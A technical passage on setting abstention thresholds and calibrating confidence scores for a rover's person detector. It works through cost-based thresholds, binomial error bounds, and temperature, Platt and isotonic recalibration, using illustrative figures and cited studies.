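If the scores are calibrated, these rates must be below 10% and 0.5%, because every frame that leads to "person" has a score above 0.9 and every frame that leads to "no person" has a score below 0.005. The test results are consistent with calibration but don't prove it, since scores could be wrong in many ways and still meet both limits.

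The three missed people cost 300, the 45 needless stops cost 225 and the 952 slowdowns cost 476, for a total of 1,001, or about 0.10 per frame. If the abstraction layer had asserted "person" in all 952 doubtful frames, the cost would have been 0.48 per frame. If it had asserted "no person" in all of them, the cost would have been 1.02 per frame. The third belief is clearly worth having at these costs.

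The 0.10 estimate is rough. Three misses account for almost a third of the cost, and another 10,000 frames could easily have contained one miss or seven, which alone would change the cost per frame to 0.08 or 0.14.

### When nobody agrees on the costs

The thresholds depend on a ratio that many people will refuse to state. An operator may accept that a needless stop costs five dollars in delay, but there is no comparable price for driving into a technician. If c_miss were 1,000 instead of 100, the lower threshold would fall from 0.005 to 0.0005. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same objection to cost-based rules, using the example of putting a cost on disengaging a car's autopilot.

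They can instead agree on a tolerable error rate, then use held-out data (labelled examples not used for training) to find the threshold that meets it with the highest coverage. A safety regulator may find it easier to say "at most one in 200 'no person' beliefs may be wrong" than to put a price on an injury. Choosing an error rate still means weighing injuries against slowing down, since a stricter rate makes the agent slow down more, but the people involved don't have to agree on the reasons for their choice.

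One can also limit abstention and minimize the errors that remain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets two limits on how often a classifier may abstain. Its method uses the ROC curve, which shows how the detection rate and the false alarm rate change with the threshold.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, likewise set a maximum rejection rate, but gave each class its own threshold and searched for the combination with the highest accuracy. They classified pixels in aerial images of farmland as one of five types of ground, such as potatoes or bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same pixels they used for the comparison. A single threshold is equivalent to five equal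 ones, so the best combination can't do worse than a single threshold on those pixels. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new images.

A risk-coverage curve shows the relation between error and abstention. The designer sorts the test inputs by score, moves the threshold down the list and plots the error rate among the accepted inputs against the share accepted. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured such curves for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives points from the curve for ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring ones.

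| Tolerated error rate | Measured error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6.3% | 94.8% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 88.5% |
| 3% | 2.7% | 71.0% |
| 2% | 1.9% | 59.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 38.1% |

Lowering the tolerated rate from 7% to 5% reduces coverage by about 6 percentage points, but lowering it from 2% to 1% reduces coverage by 21 points. As Chow's analysis predicts, the last errors take the most abstentions to remove.

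### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives a 2% error rate on held-out data may do worse on new inputs, because the sample may have been a lucky one. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore devised a procedure that allows for luck. The designer supplies a trained classifier, m labelled examples, a tolerated error rate r and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The procedure then works as follows:

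1. Sort the examples by the classifier's confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the examples at or above it.
3. From that count, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate of accepted inputs.
4. If the bound is below r, try a lower threshold to increase coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the search range in this way, and return the final threshold with its bound.

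With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than the bound. In their ImageNet experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and used about 25,000 images to choose the thresholds and another 25,000 to test them. At a guaranteed error rate of 2%, ResNet-50 answered almost 60% of the test images. The measured error rate stayed below the bound in every ImageNet experiment they reported.

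The networks are long out of date, but the guarantee does not depend on how the classifier produces its confidence. If the confidence scores are poor, the procedure is still valid but less useful. The bound it returns may be far above the tolerated rate, in which case the designer learns that it found no acceptable threshold. The guarantee does assume that the examples are independent of each other and come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

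A guarantee on the overall error rate would be inadequate for the rover, because a 1% target would allow about 90 errors among its 9,048 definite beliefs, and all 90 could be missed people. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of the two kinds of error to future work, but their procedure can be applied to one belief at a time. The rover's designer would sort the frames from the lowest person score upwards, treat every frame as a candidate for "no person", and count an error whenever a person is present. This gives a lower threshold with a bound on wrong "no person" beliefs alone.

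### How many examples a rare error needs

The bound in the third step comes from the binomial distribution. If e of the m accepted examples are wrong, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m. In words, b is the error rate at which there would be only a probability δ of seeing e errors or fewer.

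With no errors, the equation shrinks to (1 − b)^m = δ. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of "no person" beliefs are wrong, as they must be if the scores below the lower threshold are calibrated. Then b is 0.005, δ is 0.05, and

m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The designer therefore needs 598 "no person" beliefs with no errors, or 947 with one error. A limit of 0.05%, which matches a c_miss of 1,000, requires 5,990 beliefs with no errors. A limit ten times stricter requires roughly ten times as much data.

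An agent whose camera takes ten frames a second could form 598 correct "no person" beliefs in a minute by watching an empty corridor. These would prove nothing, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and so come nowhere near 598 independent examples. A safer count treats each encounter with a person, or each separate stretch of corridor, as one example.

The other problem is that the classifier can't miss anyone in an empty corridor. The error rate among "no person" beliefs therefore depends on how often people are present, so the test data must contain people about as often as the waste store does. A second bound, on the share of frames containing a person that lead to a "no person" belief, will matter more to anyone who works in the store. In the illustrative test, three wrong beliefs out of 8,103 give a 95% upper bound of just under 0.1% for the first rate, while three missed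 frames out of the 1,000 with a person give about 0.8% for the second. Both calculations treat the frames as independent.

### Why trying many thresholds weakens the bound

Suppose 700 frames have person scores below 0.005, and one of them, with a score of 0.004, contains a person. A sample of 700 frames is too small to allow even one error. The designer could lower the threshold to just under 0.004, leaving 650 "no person" beliefs with no errors, and then claim that 650 exceeds the required minimum of 598.

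The claim is false because the designer moved the threshold in response to the error. Almost any set of test frames has some threshold just below its lowest-scoring person, and the frames under that threshold necessarily contain no errors. The calculation behind the 598 is valid for a threshold fixed before anyone saw the results.

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with each threshold added. With 20 independent bounds, it would be 64%. Bounds calculated from the same frames are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but the designer cannot assume it is still 5%.

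A standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, each gets a δ of 0.0025, and the number of error-free beliefs needed rises from 598 to 1,196. Geifman and El-Yaniv build this correction into their procedure, which halves the search range at each step and so needs only about log₂ m trials for m images. For 25,000 images that is 15 trials, so each bound uses a fifteenth of δ.

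The designer can also choose the threshold on one set of frames and calculate the bound on another, in which case a single bound is enough. A single bound is also enough for the threshold of 0.005, since it came from costs and not from test results. This no longer holds if the designer then adjusts the costs until the test results look good.

### When a higher threshold fails to reduce error

All of these methods assume that a stricter threshold gives a lower error rate among the remaining beliefs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states exactly when this is true. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of scores where the classifier is more accurate than it is at higher scores. This follows because the accuracy above a low threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy in the range just above it and the accuracy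 beyond that range, so removing the lower range raises accuracy only if the classifier was less accurate there.

An inversion zone could arise if the rover's store had high-visibility jackets hanging on hooks and the classifier gave them very high person scores. Suppose that, of the 945 "person" beliefs in the test, 300 had scores between 0.90 and 0.95, with 9 of them wrong, and 645 had higher scores, with 36 wrong. Raising the upper threshold to 0.95 would increase the error rate from 4.8% to 5.6%, and the rover would slow down more often. A designer can find such zones by calculating the error rate for each range of scores on held-out data, as Doku advises.

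Doku tested the idea mainly on systems that rank or recommend things. In one experiment with film ratings, the confidence score was the number of earlier observations. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, raising the threshold reduced accuracy at three steps, the same number as abstaining at random. Measuring disagreement among several models, or accounting for how recent the data were, reduced this to one or two. Even a large number of old observations may be a poor guide to current tastes. The paper is a single-author company preprint, and film ratings are very different from camera images, but the check it recommends takes almost no effort.

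Even without inversion zones, a classifier can rank its inputs poorly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If a classifier is right on 90% of inputs, the ideal ranking would let it answer those 90% without error. Real classifiers fall short, partly because some images are ambiguous and partly because their scores rank some wrong predictions above correct ones.

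Rabanser and Papernot tested several ways to close the gap on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, greatly improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. At a given coverage, a correction can change which inputs are accepted only if it reorders their scores, as averaging several networks can.

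An order-preserving correction matters a great deal if the designer calculated the threshold from costs, because a frame's score may move from one side of 0.005 to the other, but it changes nothing if the designer chose the threshold from data to meet an error rate, because the threshold then moves with the scores. Rabanser and Papernot analyze only the case where all errors count equally and name unequal costs as an open problem, so their results don't directly show how far a rover's "no person" beliefs are from ideal.

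They also found that the gap widened when the images changed, for example when they added artificial corruption or used tissue scans from a different hospital. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, examined a case where the input contained less information. He gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer versions, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. With up to 18 frames per video, raising the confidence threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, while coverage fell from 98.7% to 63.7%.

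With only six frames per video, the model's median confidence was still 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence. His figures are more reassuring than this conclusion because the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, with coverage dropping to 53.7%. The threshold worked here, but one model and 300 questions are too few to rely on.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate a model's confidence scores to hide errors or deny people a service while the model's accuracy stays high. A designer who buys a classifier should therefore test its confidence scores as well as its accuracy.

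### Costs that depend on what the agent does next

A belief causes harm only through what the agent does in response. The cost of 100 for a missed person depends on the agent driving on when it believes "no person", and the cost of 0.5 for "unknown" depends on it slowing down. One can therefore object that the abstraction layer should not use costs at all, because the agent chooses its action later.

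The objection is right about where costs come from, and thresholds calculated for one set of plans can be quite wrong for another. For example, if the designer rewrote the plan for "unknown" so that the rover stopped, "unknown" would cost 5, the same as a needless stop. This is above the limit of 4.76, so the band would disappear and the third belief would serve no purpose.

Costs also vary with the situation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection is a function c(x) of the input x, so the threshold varies with x. The rover could use one pair of thresholds in a wide corridor and another beside the loading door, where slowing down blocks other vehicles. But reducing c_miss because the rover is already moving slowly would be a mistake, since the belief "no person" makes it drive on at normal speed, and the cost of a miss depends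 on that speed.

The odd response to the person in plain view has a similar explanation. A slow rover can still hit someone, so slowing down should cost more when a person is there. Let s₁ be the cost of "unknown" when a person is ahead and s₀ its cost when nobody is. The same comparisons as before give

"no person" when p < s₀ / (c_miss − s₁ + s₀)

"person" when p > (c_stop − s₀) / (c_stop − s₀ + s₁)

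If s₀ is still 0.5 and s₁ is 2, the lower threshold rises only from 0.0050 to 0.0051, but the upper one falls from 0.9 to 0.69. The rover now stops for the person in plain view, whose score is 0.79. A designer who is unsure how much harm a slow rover can do should probably spend more time estimating s₁ than working out c_stop to a second decimal place.

The cost of "unknown" is harder to estimate because the rover then looks again, and the cost includes the consequences of doing so. A value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable only if the doubt usually clears up quickly. If the rover eventually calls an operator, the cost also includes the operator's time and mistakes. Doku describes research on learning to defer, which models the human's accuracy explicitly for this reason.

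The agent doesn't need to receive probabilities, because the designer can calculate the thresholds from its plans in advance. Changing only the thresholds doesn't invalidate the agent's proof if the verification environment was unrestricted, since the model checker has already tried every combination of beliefs. Changing the plans requires running the model checker again and recalculating the costs and thresholds.

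## Checking and correcting the scores

The thresholds of 0.005 and 0.9 came from weighing consequences against probabilities, so they are right only if the rover's person score is a probability. Before using them, a designer has to compare the scores with what the frames contain. If the two disagree, the designer can correct the scores or move the thresholds.

### Measuring calibration

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used two tools that are still standard. One is the reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. The designer sorts labelled images into ranges of confidence, called bins, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

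The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of images in bin m and n is the total. Here is the calculation for 1,000 illustrative frames in three bins.

| Confidence | Frames | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
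|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| total | 1,000 | | | | 0.048 |

This classifier's confidence is too high by about 5 percentage points on average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest difference between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Here it is 0.06.

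The Brier score needs no bins. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a frame contains a person, it is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose four frames have person scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.005, and all but the third contain a person. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.99, so the Brier score is 0.31. Most of it comes from the last frame, where the classifier confidently missed a person.

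If a group of frames contains people at a rate q and the classifier gives every frame in the group the score p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A classifier therefore can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. The second term depends on how well the classifier separates frames with people from frames without them. If 10% of frames contain a person and the classifier scores every frame 0.1, it is perfectly calibrated and useless, because the agent would always receive "unknown". The calibration error of its person score is zero, but its Brier score is 0.09, while a classifier that gave 1 to every person and 0 to every empty frame would have a Brier score of zero.

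### What an average can hide

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated except on 5% of frames, where its confidence is 0.995 and its accuracy is 0.95. These frames add 0.05 × 0.045 = 0.00225 to the ECE and only about 0.0001 to the Brier score, because the Brier score squares the 0.045 gap. Both increases are small, but the agent forms wrong beliefs on 5% of these frames, ten times the 0.5% that the designer assumed from the confidence.

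The rover's threshold for "no person" is a person score of 0.005, which is equivalent to a confidence of 0.995 that nobody is ahead. If 500 of 10,000 frames score at or just below this threshold, the designer expects two or three of them to contain a person. If 25 do, the misses carry a total penalty of 2,500, at 100 each, compared with 250 for slowing down in all 500 frames.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula for this loss. Miscalibration causes no loss on inputs where the corrected score would lead to the same decision. For example, if half the frames scored 0.30 contain a person, the corrected score is 0.50, but both scores lead to "unknown". Otherwise, the loss per input is the distance between the true frequency and the threshold, multiplied by a factor that depends on the costs. For the rover's choice between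 "no person" and "unknown", that factor is c_miss, or 100. The loss is therefore 100 × (0.05 − 0.005) = 4.5 per frame, or 2,250 for all 500 frames, which is the difference between 2,500 and 250.

A designer should therefore measure calibration close to the thresholds, where the standard bins are too wide. With 15 bins of equal width, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.067, more than 13 times the rover's lower threshold. Bins with equal numbers of frames work better for the rover. In the illustrative test of 10,000 frames, 8,103 had scores below 0.005, so 12 of 15 such bins would lie entirely below the threshold. An even simpler method is to count the frames containing a person among those scored between, say, 0.002 and 0.005, and calculate a binomial upper bound for that range alone. As before, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.5% takes 598 independent frames without a person,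 but now all of them must have scores in that range.

The designer should also measure each class separately, because errors in different classes can cancel. Suppose 200 frames have a confidence of 0.9. In 100 of them the top class is "person", and 98 of those answers are right. In the other 100 the top class is "equipment", and 82 are right. Overall, 180 of the 200 answers (90%) are right, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet the "equipment" answers are wrong nearly twice as often as their confidence implies, and some of those wrong answers will be for frames that show a person. The designer should plot the person score for every frame, including those where another class comes first, because the rover's beliefs depend on that score in all of them.

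### Overconfident and underconfident networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a 110-layer network, whose confidence was well above its accuracy. Most of the networks they tested, on images and text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

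The training objective offers a partial explanation. Training usually minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(s), where s is the score given to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the negative log-likelihood further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its negative log-likelihood on those images rose, so its probabilities became less reliable. Guo and colleagues found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but did not claim to have shown the cause.

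Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that recent networks are underconfident, although many engineers still assume that neural networks are generally overconfident. They compared three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), which were pretrained on a much larger image collection before their final training on ImageNet. They tested all six on 90% of ImageNet's validation images and kept the other 10% for fitting corrections. The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038.

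Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in safety-critical work. It is certainly safer than overconfidence for the rover, but the third belief then causes needless delays. If the classifier gives most empty corridors a person score of 0.02 when the true frequency is 0.0004, the rover slows down in all of them.

They then tested the networks on images unlike the training data: 95 altered versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and two collections of new photographs. As the corruption became more severe, the older networks' calibration worsened, but the newer ones' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs gathered later by the original method, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Images unlike the training data generally raise confidence relative to accuracy,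 which partly offsets the error in a network that starts out underconfident. Nothing guarantees that the two errors would offset each other in a waste store.

A correction fitted on ordinary images removes the initial underconfidence and therefore the cancellation. Hekler and colleagues found that correcting EVA's scores raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption.

The results on medical images are probably closer to the rover's situation. Hekler and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on four medical collections, ranging from 780 to about 109,000 images. ConvNeXt and ResNet, which use convolution (small filters that scan the image), were consistently better calibrated than BEiT and the Vision Transformer, which don't. On corrupted skin images, the calibration of all the networks worsened as their error rate rose, even for the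 newer ones that had held up well on ImageNet. The researchers conclude that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar images, not from the networks' design. A company building the rover would also adapt a pretrained network with a few thousand images of its own, so it would have to draw the diagram for the adapted network to find out whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

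### When the labels themselves are doubtful

All these measurements treat the label as the truth. When several people label an image and disagree, researchers usually keep the majority's answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tested how this affects calibration. He used images from CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human answers per image, and sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, for which 100 people judged how the sentences were logically related. He corrected each classifier's scores once using single labels and once using the full distribution of human answers. He then calculated the Brier score for each version against the human distribution, summing the squared differences over all classes.

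The correction based on single labels did worse in all nine comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. It left the scores too extreme, because a classifier that is 99% sure of the majority's answer looks well calibrated even when a third of the labellers disagreed.

The image result is weak evidence because Dogah's two corrections differ in more than their labels. He fitted one by minimizing the negative log-likelihood and the other by minimizing the Brier score, which he also used to compare them. This probably gave the second an advantage, which could account for most of the 0.002 gap. The gaps in the sentence results are too large to dismiss in the same way, but in half of those comparisons the classifiers chose the majority's answer only 50% to 53% of the time, out of three possible answers. The work is a single-author preprint.

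Whether someone was standing behind the rack has a definite answer, whereas there may be no further fact to settle a disagreement about what a sentence implies. If three of ten labellers see a person in a blurred frame, 0.3 measures how hard the frame is to read, which may differ from the probability that a person was there. The rover's designer would do better to check another source, such as a second camera or the store's entry log, and to use disagreement among the labellers to choose which frames to check.

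### Three ways to correct the scores

Recalibration methods change only the output of a trained network, not the network itself. They need labelled images that the network has not seen in training, and the designer needs a separate set to test the result.

**Temperature scaling** divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The designer finds T as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the labelled images and store the logits.
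2. Choose a trial value of T, divide the logits by it and calculate the softmax scores.
3. Calculate the negative log-likelihood of the correct classes.
4. Adjust T until this is as low as possible, then keep T fixed in use.

A temperature above 1 moves the scores closer together, and a temperature below 1 moves them apart. The logits 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 from the rover's first image gave a person score of 0.786. Dividing them by T = 2 gives 1.0, 0.25 and −0.5, and the person score falls to 0.590. The temperature never changes how the classes rank within an image, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

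When confident answers are wrong too often, a higher temperature lowers the negative log-likelihood. At T = 1, a wrong two-class answer with a confidence of 0.995 gives the correct class a score of 0.005 and adds 5.30 to the total. At T = 2, the same error adds 2.72. If the answer is right, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases its contribution from 0.005 to 0.068. For answers at this confidence, T = 2 therefore gives a lower total than T = 1 when more than about 2.4% are wrong.

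**Platt scaling** is for yes-or-no questions, where the classifier has a single logit z. It replaces the score with

1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

and fits both a and b by the same criterion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which b is zero, with a = 1/T. The extra number is useful when a classifier leans towards one answer. Temperature scaling always leaves a two-class score of 0.5 at 0.5, so it cannot correct a classifier that scores people too low across the whole range, but b can.

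**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower probability, with no set formula relating the two. It finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes in squared error. A standard method sorts the frames by score and labels each one 1 for a person or 0 for nobody. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the one after it.

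| Raw score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merger | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The first column of results ought to worry the rover's designer, because isotonic regression gives a corrected score of exactly 0 to every frame that scored below the lowest-scoring person in the fitting data. This is the mistake of placing a threshold just below the one observed error and then claiming that no errors occur below it. A score of 0 is below the lower threshold wherever it is set, so the abstraction layer would assert "no person" however serious a miss might be. If the designer uses isotonic regression, the lowest step needs a binomial upper bound instead of 0.

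The table below gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling in two of the studies. The two studies used different kinds of bins, so ECE values are comparable only within a row.

| Network and images | Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.021 |
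| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.094 | 0.016 |

More flexible corrections are not reliably better. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full table of weights. With 100 classes, they had to fit 10,100 numbers using 5,000 images. Matrix scaling raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 25.5%. Isotonic regression lowered the original 16.5% only to 5.0%. Hekler and colleagues found that a version of isotonic regression worked better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more dependable on the medical images. For a waste store with limited data, temperature or Platt scaling is the sensible place to start.

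Even the best results in the table leave an average error of more than 0.01, which is at least twice the rover's lower threshold. A good ECE after correction therefore doesn't show that a corrected score of 0.005 means a probability of 0.005, and the designer still has to count how many of the inputs scored near the threshold contain people.

### Which beliefs a correction changes

Suppose the designer finds that the rover's classifier is overconfident and that the right temperature, T, is 2. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the classifier has just two classes, "person" and "nobody". Temperature scaling then takes the T-th root of the odds, p/(1 − p). A raw score of 0.005 means odds of 1 to 199. The square root of 199 is about 14.1, so the corrected odds are 1 to 14.1, and the corrected score is 0.066. With c_miss at 100, asserting "no person" on such a frame has an expected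 cost of 6.6, compared with 0.5 for slowing down.

The thresholds of 0.005 and 0.9 apply to corrected scores. Squaring their odds gives the equivalent thresholds for raw scores, about 0.000025 and 0.988. The table shows the results when the designer corrects the scores and keeps the thresholds derived from the costs.

| Raw score | Corrected score | Belief from raw score | Belief from corrected score |
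|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | no person | no person |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | no person | unknown |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | unknown | unknown |
| 0.79 | 0.66 | unknown | unknown |
| 0.97 | 0.85 | person | unknown |
| 0.995 | 0.93 | person | person |

Every change is from a definite belief to "unknown", because a temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. An underconfident classifier needs a temperature below 1, which turns some "unknown" beliefs into definite ones. At T = 0.5, for example, the abstraction layer should assert "no person" for any raw score below 0.066.

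By contrast, if the designer chooses the threshold from data and refits it after a strictly increasing correction, the threshold moves with the scores and no beliefs change. Suppose "no person" beliefs met the agreed error rate below a raw score of 0.001, and the correction maps 0.001 to 0.031. The same search on the corrected scores would then give a threshold of 0.031, and the same frames would fall below it.

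Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for thresholds that come from costs. Among all decisions based only on the score, correcting it perfectly and applying the cost threshold gives the lowest expected cost. If the true frequency never falls as the raw score rises, leaving the scores alone and moving the threshold achieves the same. Finding the new threshold requires the same measurements as correcting the scores. Moving the threshold would also require the abstraction layer to work with the logit, for which the lower threshold is about −10.6, because software that rounds scores to four decimal places reports 0.000025 as 0.

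Correcting the scores has an advantage over setting a threshold on the raw score when higher scores aren't always more reliable. Because of the high-visibility jackets on their hooks, the rover's "person" label was wrong 3% of the time for scores between 0.90 and 0.95, but 5.6% of the time for higher scores. If needless stops were bad enough to require a 95% probability before asserting "person", the abstraction layer should assert "person" in the lower range and "unknown" in the higher one. Histogram binning makes this possible by replacing the scores in each range with the frequency observed there. A single threshold on the raw score can't do it, and neither can temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression, because they never turn a higher raw score into a lower corrected one.

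Changing the temperature or a threshold without rechecking the other is dangerous. Suppose a test supports a raw threshold of 0.001, and an engineer later installs a correction with T = 0.5 without changing the threshold. A corrected score of 0.001 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.031, so the agent now receives "no person" for many frames that the test never included. This invalidates the bound even though the calibration has improved. The temperature and the thresholds should therefore be stored and tested together.

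### People hidden by the average

A correction can also be right on average but wrong in particular places. Suppose 0.4% of the frames with a corrected score of 0.004 contain a person. Nine-tenths of these frames show open corridor, and 0.1% of those contain a person. The other tenth show the spaces between drum racks, and 3.1% of those do. The score is calibrated, since 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.031 = 0.004. But it is below the lower threshold, so the rover drives past the racks even though the probability of a person there is six times that threshold.

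Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation among inputs with the same score the grouping loss. A correction based on the score alone cannot reduce it, because all these frames have the same score. The abstraction layer needs other information, such as the rover's position on its map. It could then use a separate correction for the racks, provided the designer has enough frames from there to fit one. Multicalibration generalizes this by requiring scores to match frequencies within many groups of inputs at once. In experiments on text, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that multicalibration reduced decision losses more than ordinary recalibration did, and took less work than retraining the network.

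### Changes of order with several classes

With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Confidence depends on how far each rival class's logit is behind the top one, and changing the temperature affects two distant rivals differently from one close rival. For example, it can reverse the ranking of an input with a single serious rival 1.5 logits behind and an input with two rivals each 2.5 behind.

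| | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: one rival, 1.5 behind | 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.818 | 1 / (1 + e^−0.75) = 0.679 |
| B: two rivals, 2.5 behind | 1 / (1 + 2e^−2.5) = 0.859 | 1 / (1 + 2e^−1.25) = 0.636 |

If the threshold accepts only one of the two, that one is B before the correction and A after it. Their ranking reverses at a temperature of 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

The same can happen to the rover's person score near its lower threshold. In one frame, "equipment" is 5.5 logits ahead of "person" and "empty floor" is negligible. In another, "equipment" and "empty floor" are each 4.7 logits ahead of "person". The person scores for the two frames are 0.0041 and 0.0045 at T = 1, but 0.060 and 0.046 at T = 2, so raising the temperature reverses which frame appears more likely to contain a person.

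Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example but argue that such exchanges are very rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That seems too strong. A pair changes places whenever the temperature at which its confidences are equal lies between 1 and the fitted temperature, which doesn't require finely tuned logits. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small, since temperature scaling hardly changed how well their classifiers abstained. They mention earlier studies that disagree. One group found that temperature scaling can improve abstention slightly, and another found that calibration can make it worse.

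They are right that rounding scores into groups does harm. Histogram binning gives every input in a range the same score, so a threshold can no longer separate them. Isotonic regression also creates ties, as in the example where three frames all received 0.33. Rabanser and Papernot describe it as preserving the order, which is true only if one ignores the ties. If an error-rate target would have placed the threshold between 0.05 and 0.20, the threshold now has to accept all three frames or none.

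### Does the confidence leave anything out?

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a network contains information about its own errors that its confidence does not reflect. They trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether each answer would be wrong. If it predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier could choose better when to abstain. On CIFAR-10, the second network had almost no advantage over confidence over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it had a large advantage for an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, and almost none for an average of five networks. On a collection of car photographs, the advantage was small only for the average of five networks.

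A rover team could run this test on its own classifier before switching to a larger one. If the second network predicts errors well, the abstraction layer can use its output as another reason to assert "unknown".

### Label smoothing

Some training methods improve calibration but make abstention worse. The most common is label smoothing. An ordinary training label gives the correct class a target of 1 and the others 0. Label smoothing takes a small share α from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and the rover's three classes, the targets become 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. This discourages extreme scores and often improves accuracy a little.

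A network that matched these targets perfectly would give every empty corridor a person score of 0.033. That is above the 0.005 threshold, so the agent would never receive "no person" and the rover would never drive at full speed. Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 can fix this by lowering the score to about 0.001.

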